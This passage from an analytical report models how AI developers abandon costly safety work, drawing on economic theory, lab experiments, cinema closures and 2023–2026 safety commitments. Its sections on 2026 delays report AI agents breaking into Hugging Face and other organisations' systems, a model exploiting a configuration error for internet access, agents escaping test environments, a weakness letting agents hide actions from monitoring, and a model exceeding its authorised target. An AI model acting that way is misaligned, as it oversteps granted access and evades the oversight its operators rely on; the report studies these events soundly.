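Both models have only two firms. The argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number, because each firm that stops there knows the others will see it and stop in turn. Doubt about rivals is harder to overcome in a larger group, because the danger continues as long as any firm is still developing, so a firm that stops needs all its rivals to follow. In the milder case above, a firm had to believe there was at least a 44% chance that its one rival was willing to follow. With four independent rivals and the same payoffs, it would need to believe the chance was about 81% for each of them.

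Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three or more developers racing through a dangerous period. The period starts when AI can automate software engineering for AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses once what share of its computing power to use for building more capable systems. In the paper's main example, three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%.

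If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the group gets only part of the benefit. Each developer also races harder when there are more of them, provided that adding a developer does not by itself add danger. In Gan's model, developers cannot respond to each other over time, so there is no war of attrition, but the model suggests that one company can achieve less by going first than two-firm results imply.

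In Gan's results, discounting at about 3% a year explains little of the racing, and competition for the prize explains most of it. This finding is weakened by how Gan set the strength of the competition. He chose it so that developers would race at an assumed speed, so competition had to account for whatever discounting and the shared danger did not. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

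### Firms that care only about profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster costs a firm only its future profit. They note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A firm that considered the harm to others as bad as the loss of its own business would stop racing at half the disaster rate at which it would otherwise stop.

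Concern for profit alone does little to restrain a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a year of full-speed development would triple a company's profit if its rival did no development, a year of the rival's development would cut the company's profit by about 40%, and safety advances at half speed. The lower cutoff is then a disaster rate of about 0.3 a year, or a 26% chance of disaster in the first year. A company that cared only about profit and put the chance at 5% a year would race. The models probably overstate how much danger such a company would accept, because they assume that development keeps raising profit at the same rate indefinitely, and growth that fast cannot last.

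Other motives can work against restraint. An executive who believes the world is safer with his own company in the lead may refuse to stop under any conditions. To a rival, that company is the type that never stops, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

### Development that costs nothing

Neither model includes a direct cost of development, although training frontier models is very expensive. Including that cost would make stopping more attractive. With a rival at a standstill, the firm that earns $1 billion a year, discounts at 30% and raises its profit at 50% a year by developing stops when the disaster rate reaches 50%. If development cost it $500 million a year, and stopping saved that money, it would stop at 35%. With this cost included, the discount rate matters even when stopping ends the danger. A less patient firm stops sooner because it gives more weight to the immediate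 saving relative to later profit growth.

Only costs that a firm can avoid have this effect. A company that has already committed to years of payments for computing power saves little by leaving it idle, and it may be counting on revenue from future models to cover those payments. Anthropic's purchase commitments far exceed its cash, so a long stop could threaten its survival. The firms in *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, can survive on income from their existing products forever.

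### Safety that advances by itself

In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, so a contest over who drops safety work first can affect the contest over who slows down. If the developers in the example gave up enough of that work to cut *g* from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise from 5% and 10% a year to 7.5% and 15%. At a disaster rate of 6% a year, two firms that could previously have paced each other would then race.

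## What experiments and shrinking industries show about holding times

Experimenters can set the running cost and the prize exactly, so they can compare people's holding times with those the theory predicts. Two laboratory studies did this for contests in which each player knows only their own cost. People gave up somewhat earlier than predicted in one study and almost exactly when predicted in the other.

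### Holding out in the laboratory

For *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) ran 22 sessions with 282 people at the University of Mannheim. In their main set-up, two people competed for a prize of 100 points, worth 50 euro cents, while a clock ran on their screens. Each second cost a player between 2.2 and 4.4 points, with every value in that range equally likely. The first player to press a stop button lost, and both paid for the time that had passed. Most people played 24 rounds.

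According to the researchers' formula, a player who pays 3.3 points a second should hold out for at most 18 seconds. At 2.75 points the limit is 42 seconds, and at 3.85 it is seven. Players with higher costs did give up earlier, but limits averaged 18% below the predicted ones. Contests were about 21% shorter than the predicted average of 14 seconds. If contests between two developers with hidden prizes were also 21% shorter than predicted, the mean holding time in the earlier example would be 2.6 years instead of 3.3.

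In related contests, people usually spend more than theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier experiments on auctions in which every bidder pays its own bid, win or lose, and people overbid in four of them. In Mannheim, people who met a new opponent every round behaved in much the same way as those who kept the same one, so the shortfall there did not come from partners agreeing to go easy on each other. Behaviour also did not move towards the prediction with practice.

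Watching costs grow may itself make people give up. The researchers also ran a version in which players typed in their limits beforehand and the computer settled the contest at once. Limits in that version were only 8% below the prediction, a gap that could be due to chance. Dislike of risk lowers the predicted limits, so it could explain part of the shortfall in the version with the clock, but it should affect both versions equally. A company that reviews its safety spending every quarter is closer to the version with the clock.

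In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's theory of exit on 190 people at two American universities. Two players shared a market in which each earned 100 points a second, and a player left alone in it earned 400. Each player had a private cost per second. Every second there was a 1% chance that the round would end, which works like a discount rate. Players received $1 for every 3,000 points they earned in one randomly chosen round, and took home about $15 on average. The 20 rounds produced 1,900 contests, although the paper reports 3,800, apparently because it counts each contest once for each player.

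A player whose cost was below 100 made money even while sharing the market, so they never needed to leave. Fewer than 2% of players were in this position in half of the sessions, and 14% were in the other half. In theory, everyone else should leave sooner when such rivals are more common. By the paper's equation, a player with a cost of 250 should last 30 seconds in the first group of sessions and 23 seconds in the second. For a player with a cost of 200, the times are 87 and 63 seconds.

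People left close to these times. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and contests were shorter in sessions with more players who never needed to leave. The player with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the one with the lower cost in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. These results come from the last ten rounds of each session, when players had some practice. They provide little evidence about players with low costs, because the researchers seldom saw when those players planned to leave.

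Half of the sessions charged players for staying in the market, and half paid them for leaving it. Players behaved alike in both, even though in many other experiments people weigh a loss more heavily than a missed gain of the same size. This gives some support for the way the exit rate formula adds a developer's spending on safeguards to the income it gives up by delaying a product.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one found early exits. For example, the prize in Mannheim was a single payment, and nobody could stay without paying. Still, an error of about 20% is small compared with the uncertainty about a developer's prize or discount rate, either of which can change the predicted holding time severalfold.

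The theory does much worse when players know each other's costs. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three people, who all knew the costs, waited for one of them to volunteer. The theory predicted that one particular player would volunteer immediately. That player volunteered only 41% of the time, not much more than the one in three expected by chance. Hörisch and Kirchkamp add that people in this experiment held out for much longer than predicted. An analyst who can see that one developer is weaker should therefore be wary of predicting that it will drop its safety work at once. The theory's success in experiments with hidden costs doesn't support that prediction, because no player in them could tell who was weaker.

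### Bidders who stay too long

People sometimes hold out for much longer than the theory predicts. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Augenblick studied online auctions in which the last bidder left wins and no one recovers what they spent on bidding. Unless such an auction ends immediately, bidders in equilibrium should break even on each bid on average, as contestants do on each extra day of the basic contest. Across 166,000 auctions, the sellers' average profit margin was above 50%, so the bidders together paid far more than their winnings were worth.

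Augenblick argues that bidders in penny auctions continue because they have already spent so much. These auctions may also attract people who overrate their chances, whereas the laboratory studies assigned everyone to a contest. If executives reasoned like these bidders, each year of spending on safety would make a developer less likely to stop.

That pattern would be hard to recognise in the record because hidden prizes also make the exit rate fall over time. A falling rate among AI companies would fit either explanation.

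### American cinemas in the age of television

Field evidence on firms is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know a firm's costs. Takahashi followed 9,768 American cinemas in 2,606 counties from 1949 to 1955, using a trade yearbook that listed every cinema in the country. Television was spreading, and yearly attendance at the average cinema fell from about 262,000 to 164,000. Nearly all cinemas had one screen, so an owner could not close part of the business. Of the 9,768 cinemas, 1,836 had shut by 1955.

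In Takahashi's extension of the theory to several firms, each closure starts a new contest. The owners who remain infer that their remaining rivals have lower costs than the one who just left. Their profits also jump because they have one fewer competitor. For a while nobody loses money or closes, until demand falls far enough that owners again start waiting for each other to leave.

Takahashi estimated the hidden costs from the pattern of closures. He used the number of cinemas that each county supported in 1949 to estimate how much competition reduced profits. He used closures in counties with a single cinema, where there was no rival to outlast, to estimate how much television reduced demand. He could then work out when cinemas with rivals would have closed if their owners had known each other's costs, and attribute the remaining delay to hidden information.

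In the counties with any delay, cinemas closed on average 2.7 years later than would have maximised their joint profit. The version that Takahashi published in 2015 gives the same figure. In the median county, the delay cost the cinemas 4.9% of their profits. He points out that film-goers may have benefited from having more cinemas to choose from.

However, only five weeks of the 2.7 years came from a war of attrition of the kind that two developers might fight over safety work, with owners running at a loss in the hope that a rival would close first. The other 2.6 years or so arose because an owner who is still making money has no reason to close merely because a rival would gain.

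| Average delay in closing | All counties | Counties with two cinemas |
|---|---|---|
| Owners ignore what rivals would gain | 2.58 years | 2.22 years |
| Owners do not know each other's costs | 0.10 years | 0.15 years |
| The same, if demand had stayed constant | 1.06 years | 1.84 years |

The last row comes from a simulation where television stops spreading. Owners then wait ten times as long, because the cost of waiting stops rising and the winner can expect profits that don't shrink. The market for AI is not shrinking, so this row is a better guide to it than the other two. It is also less certain, because Takahashi never observed a county where demand held steady.

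Takahashi assumed that the cinema with the highest costs closes first, but had no cost figures to test this. His model also gives the right number of closures in only 59% of the counties that had two or three cinemas, and in 23% of those that had more than five.

Closures tended to come close together. In about three-quarters of the counties with at least two closures, the second followed the first within two years. One possible reason, according to the theory, is that hidden costs delay the first of two closures but not the second. A sharp fall in local demand could also close both. If two AI developers dropped their safety work within a few months of each other, the second might be copying the first, or both might be responding to the same change in the market.

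### People and language models in an AI race

None of these studies involved a choice about safety. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han included one, but players could switch between safe and unsafe play in every round, so it measured how often people played unsafe rather than how long they kept playing safe.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared its participants with a simulated population that tends to copy successful strategies. Some simulated players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest open with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copy their rival's last move. The simulation's main prediction was 98% unsafe play when the maximum risk of losing everything is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%, but the participants made no such switch. The simulation came closer to their behaviour only when the researchers made its players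 much more erratic. These results therefore give little support to a safety policy that relies on developers responding sharply to a change in their own risk.

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the race, 30 times each, against copies of themselves. The models differed widely in how often they played unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
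| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 did not always stay safe after a safe start. When the researchers grouped similar races together, all of its races fell into groups that open with both players safe. It played unsafe in 33% of its choices over five rounds, so it must have done so in about 40% of its choices after the first round.

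A model's average can be close to the human one even if the model plays differently from people. People used all eleven common patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most models kept to a few. Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind, and the choices of two of the Gemini models depended more on the level of risk.

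In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which resembles the human tendency to take risks when behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). This one-sentence description of a fictional executive changed the rate of unsafe play more than the model's position in the race did.

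It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main test of understanding used another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. The findings are evidence of how these models play a race described to them, but provide hardly any evidence of what the companies that built the models would do.

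### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

A developer that drops safety work stays in the market, whereas the loser of a contest over market exit leaves and the winner takes over its customers. When the American bookseller Borders went bankrupt in 2011, after losing money since 2006, analysts expected its rival Barnes & Noble to pick up more than half of the closing shops' business, according to Takahashi.

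This difference could remove the contest. Suppose that in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues a player's income rose only from 100 to 200 points a second when its rival left, instead of to 400, because the rival kept half of the gain. Any player with a cost above 200 should then leave at once. In the sessions with the wider range of costs, at least one player should leave immediately in about 85% of contests, compared with 27% in the original design. Long holdouts would therefore be rare, so people's good timing would not help predict them.

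The experimenters chose payoffs that made outlasting a rival worthwhile for most players. In the AI race, the payoffs made unsafe play more profitable in every round, whatever the rival did. Neither design shows which situation real developers face, and neither covers the narrow range between them, in which dropping safety work is profitable but outlasting a rival is more profitable. Researchers could test that case and observe holding times directly by adding a 30% chance of discovery to the race and making a player's first unsafe choice permanent.

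The experiments also leave out the risk of a shared disaster. In the AI race experiment, a setback affects only the winner's earnings, so a careful player who finishes behind a reckless one is safe. Real developers would have to consider that a rival's cuts to safety work could ruin them too.

Players in the laboratory also learn of an exit immediately, and each decides alone, with only a few euros or dollars at stake. A developer may be slow to notice that a rival has cut its testing, and its own decision has to go through executives, investors and staff who disagree. Both delays could make a developer hold out longer than predicted, for reasons unrelated to the prize.

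## How long AI developers have kept their safety commitments

Some of AI developers' public safety promises have already failed. The two clearest cases are promises made in 2023. Within a year, OpenAI gave up a promise of computing power for safety work, and after two years and five months, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause.

### Two promises from 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem within four years and named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as the team's leaders. The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so that amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. If capacity increased fivefold, the share would fall from 20% to 4%.

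The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that it would spread the work across its other research groups. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never allocated it the promised computing power. The promise had no schedule, so a company that meant to hand over most of the computing power in the fourth year could have given the team very little in the first and still claimed to be keeping its word. OpenAI could no longer make that claim after it dissolved the team.

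A rival watching OpenAI in early 2024 would probably have assumed that its safety work was fully funded. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only after the team was gone, so it may have begun months before it became public.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Building the safeguards cost money from the start. Anthropic would have to pause only if the safeguards fell behind, but a pause could then become very expensive because rivals would continue training.

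Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote of reinforcing what had worked, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. These measures also cost something, but much less than stopping a training run.

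Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation for the change, but not a wrong one. It seems fair to count the change as a dropped commitment, because the promise to pause now lapses when rivals are close behind, which is when pausing would be expensive.

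### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's new clause resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If two developers adopted the clause and neither was clearly ahead, neither would have to pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

The clause is part of a policy that changes often. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five in less than five months of 2026, including versions in April and May and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Version 3.4 still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A promise may therefore remain in force in name while its content changes.

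OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out the safeguards that its most dangerous models need. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say that the company may adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

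Anthropic's policy had a similar provision from October 2024. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the American government to act. The original pledge to pause had therefore become less absolute well before version 3.0 removed it.

A developer that expected to profit from being the last careful company would have little use for a clause that lets it follow a careless rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted such clauses, which suggests that they doubted they would profit from being the last careful company. But they may only have wanted to keep their options open.

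The main commitments to continuing work, with their outcomes at the start of December 2026, are:

| Promise | Cost to the developer | Outcome | Reason given | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: computing power for Superalignment | A fifth of its capacity in July 2023 | Team dissolved, May 2024 | Work would move to other teams | Anthropic still had its pause pledge |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Safeguards, and lost ground in any pause | Dropped, February 2026 | Competition and lack of regulation | OpenAI had allowed itself to loosen safeguards |
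| OpenAI, December 2023: safeguards for high-risk models | Testing and later releases | Loosened, April 2025; still in force | A rival might release a risky system | Anthropic had a similar clause |
| Anthropic, February 2026: delay while it has a significant lead | Lost ground, but only when ahead | In force | None needed | OpenAI's framework still applied |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026: outside evaluators within the company | Staff time and exposure of faults | In force | None needed | Each made the same promise |

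### Delays of a few weeks

A delay is meant to end, so ending one counts as dropping a commitment only if the developer cuts it short. Most delays in 2026 followed security failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

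In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents had found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet.

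Those repairs give OpenAI a reason for resuming when it did, but outsiders have only partly checked them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

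OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the planned October date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the replacement chiefly as a better and cheaper tool for professional work.

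A misconfigured test environment, run by an outside company, gave Anthropic's models internet access, and four models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises. Anthropic wrote in a post at the end of August that the training pause had lasted several weeks. Separately, its prospectus described a delay of more than a month in the initial training of a new model. Anthropic used the time to strengthen its defences against theft. The postponement it announced in November may extend that delay or concern another model.

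| Delay in 2026 | Length | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training for release, August | 2 weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | 2.5 to 7 weeks | Never released; GPT-6.2 replaced it on 17 November |
| Anthropic, riskier training exercises, August | Several weeks | Over |
| Anthropic, initial training of a new model, disclosed in October | More than a month | May have continued into the next delay |
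| Anthropic, pre-training of its next model, November | At least 6 weeks | Continuing until at least January |

Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The length of the delay can't be measured without both a planned and an actual launch date.

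None of the completed delays with a known length lasted much longer than seven weeks. They are evidence that developers will accept the cost of a pause with a definite purpose, such as repairing a leak, but much less evidence about how long a developer would bear a cost that recurred every year. A company can tell its investors when a repair will be finished, but not when a contest over safety work will end.

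### What the companies disclose about spending

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, so outsiders can now see how much it spends on computing power, but not how much of that goes to safety.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers. Free access took at most $640 million, and training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. That last category includes both teaching a model to write code and testing whether it will deceive its users, and safety spending isn't listed separately. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the total among training, research and customers.

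The running cost depends heavily on the missing share. If safety work took 5% of the $5.93 billion, it would cost about $590 million a year in computing power. If it took 20%, the share OpenAI once promised, it would cost about $2.4 billion. Wages and the cost of delays would add to these figures, and any revenue from the work would reduce them.

Even the lower figure of 5% would matter to investors. At that share, computing power for safety would have cost Anthropic about $300 million in the first half of the year, more than two-fifths of its $693 million operating loss.

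OpenAI has published less, and it has no public prospectus because it filed for a share offering confidentially and has postponed its listing until next year. Its Superalignment promise remains the best-known commitment by a developer to spend a share of its computing power on safety, but Fortune's sources said the team never received that share.

Data on staff numbers are almost as scarce. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the past 12 months. These figures imply an average of at least 5,000 employees. The dozens of engineers and more than 100 others whom Anthropic reassigned in November would be a few per cent of its staff. Nobody outside the company knows how many people were already working on safety, or which jobs it counts as safety work.

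Some disclosed sums have little to do with safety work in the sense used here. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to working with governments on the economic effects of AI. That research may be valuable, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a model will break into computer systems.

Anthropic's prospectus gives one figure from which to estimate the cost of a safeguard. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Stricter enforcement would put some of this income at risk.

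The true cost of enforcement is probably much lower. Mint suggests that the rule-breakers include rival AI companies that use Claude's answers to train their own models, and Anthropic would want to stop them for commercial reasons. Anthropic also says that its customers want more computing power than it has. While that lasts, it can sell a blocked customer's capacity to someone else. Enforcement would become expensive if Anthropic had capacity to spare, which could happen as the hardware it has ordered arrives.

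### Whether customers pay for safety

The clearest test of customers' reactions came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

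By refusing, Anthropic lost one customer and attracted many small ones. It is hard to say which mattered more. Most of the new users may have added little revenue, since customers who pay by use supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and people who download an app mostly pay by subscription, if at all. The dispute still worried the company in October, when it listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The episode also concerned who may use a model and for what, so it is weak evidence about the market for testing.

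Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause at about the same time, and its customers did not visibly punish it. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, and attributes the slower growth to how customers viewed Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. A company growing this fast could lose some cautious customers without its accounts showing it. But if many large buyers had cared strongly about the pledge, their departure would probably have left some trace.

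OpenAI seems to think that some kinds of safety attract customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the company's most aligned, meaning that its behaviour best matches what people intend. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, an older model without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. A business that lets a model update its customer records wants it to stay within its instructions, so this kind of safety also makes the product better. The work may well earn OpenAI more than it costs to run, which would give the company a commercial reason to do it even without rivals.

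The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, because OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales but could have lost more by releasing a model that exceeded its authority. A better test is whether a developer will pay for protection against dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as the use of its models to design weapons. There is hardly any public evidence on what customers would pay for such protection.

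In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it must release more capable models to attract customers and that stronger safeguards can delay those releases. Mowshowitz reads the document as playing down how much the company would pay for safety. A company seeking investors has a reason to do that, but it also has a reason to mention any large income from its safety work.

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, a rival that drops its safety work might lower the survivor's value, *V*, and so reduce the reward for holding out.

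### A crude exit rate

The exit rate can be estimated simply by dividing the number of commitments developers have dropped by the combined time that all the commitments have been in force. Commitments still in force add to the total time but not to the number dropped. Leaving them out would make commitments look shorter-lived than they are.

The five entries in the table of commitments add up to about 7.5 years as of 1 December 2026: 0.9 years for OpenAI's Superalignment promise, 2.4 for Anthropic's pledge to pause, 3.0 for OpenAI's framework, 0.8 for Anthropic's newer promise and 0.4 for the two companies' promises about evaluators combined. The companies dropped two of these commitments, so the estimated drop rate is 2/7.5, or 27% a year.

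Two drops are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 10% a year, as in the basic contest, 7.5 years of commitments would still produce two or more drops about 17% of the time. If it were 60%, they would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval, which treats drops as independent events at a constant rate, runs from 3% to 97% a year. A single promise would last about 30 years on average at the lowest rate and about one year at the highest.

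The estimate also depends on what counts as a drop:

| What counts as a drop | Drops | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of either 2023 promise | 2 | 7.5 | 27% |
| The same, plus OpenAI's loosening of its framework | 3 | 7.5 | 40% |
| Only the end of Anthropic's pause pledge, leaving out Superalignment as a promise that OpenAI never began to keep | 1 | 6.6 | 15% |
| Only the end of all costly safety work at a company | 0 | 6.6 | 0% |

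The last row comes closest to dropping out in the basic contest, where a developer either does safety work or does none. Since their first promises in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a combined 6.6 years without either company giving up all such work. But even if developers dropped out at a rate of 45% a year, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no exits over that time, so this record is still compatible with frequent exits.

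The confidence interval also doesn't account for some sources of error. People remember a promise when a company breaks it, so a list made from memory and news reports contains too many dropped commitments. Adding one more commitment that a developer had kept for three years would lower the main estimate from 27% to 19%. But a company can also quietly drop a commitment by underfunding it, and the press may never report it. The five entries are not independent, because they come from two companies that watch each other, and Anthropic made its second promise because it had given up its first.

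None of this can confirm or refute the exit rate the formula predicts, because the running cost and the prize are both undisclosed. Even if both were known, almost any plausible prediction would fall between 3% and 97%.

### Other reasons for giving up

Anthropic gave competition as its reason, but its clause about keeping a significant lead fits a race better than a war of attrition.

The order of events also fits a race better. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team 21 months before Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. If Anthropic had been holding out to be the last careful developer, it should have begun to benefit in 2024. Instead, it later complained of greater competition. However, the two promises covered different work, and OpenAI kept its other safeguards, so customers may never have seen Anthropic as the last careful developer.

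A developer might also drop safety work because it now thinks AI is less dangerous. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, whose prospectus still warned of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity eight months after version 3.0. Its executives may instead have decided that pausing would do little good if rivals continued, which is close to Polborn's assumption that the least careful player determines the danger. That belief would explain the clause about a significant lead, but a simple desire not to lose would explain it equally well.

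Politics may have contributed to the new policy. Anthropic cited the lack of regulation. It was also in a dispute with the Trump administration at about the time the policy came out, but that dispute was about weapons and surveillance and had no obvious connection with a rule on pausing. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that the companies had only themselves to blame because they had stalled regulation for years. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

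Leadership matters more in OpenAI's case. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman with the support of Sutskever, a board member, but reinstated him within days. The promise to the Superalignment team may have lost its most powerful supporter at that point, four months after OpenAI made it. A change in leadership doesn't explain Anthropic's decision, since Amodei ran the company throughout.

The public record contains two dropped commitments, too few to distinguish between the explanations, of which there are at least four. Monthly figures for the computing power that OpenAI gave the team would help a great deal. If the allocation was always small, neither the board crisis nor a rival's progress in 2024 could have caused the shortfall.

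### Laws that make some safety work compulsory

GovAI notes that company policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make some previously voluntary commitments mandatory, but they differ in how much they deter developers from dropping them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, but a developer can still withdraw one openly by publishing the changed framework and a justification. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

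New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size give developers little extra reason to continue safety work that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In theory, a penalty removes the incentive to drop that work only if it is at least as large as the developer's gain from dropping it. The publicity and lawsuits that might follow a violation could cost a company more than the fine.

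The European Union's AI Act is more demanding because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks even if they weaken their own safety policies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, comparable to the cost of a large safety programme. The expected penalty is lower because regulators may miss a violation or impose less than the maximum.

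American federal agencies can also act on what companies say about their own safety. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, formally demanded information from Anthropic on several subjects, including the safety and security of its products. A company that advertises safeguards it has abandoned could face a case for deception. Because companies that never advertised safeguards would run less of that risk, this pressure may discourage companies from making safety promises as well as from abandoning them.

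Anthropic's stock market listing will give more people a say in its decisions, but their power will be limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that a trust with no financial interest in the company will choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. In Mowshowitz's reading, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks serves good governance more than AI safety. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

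### The joint pledges of September 2026

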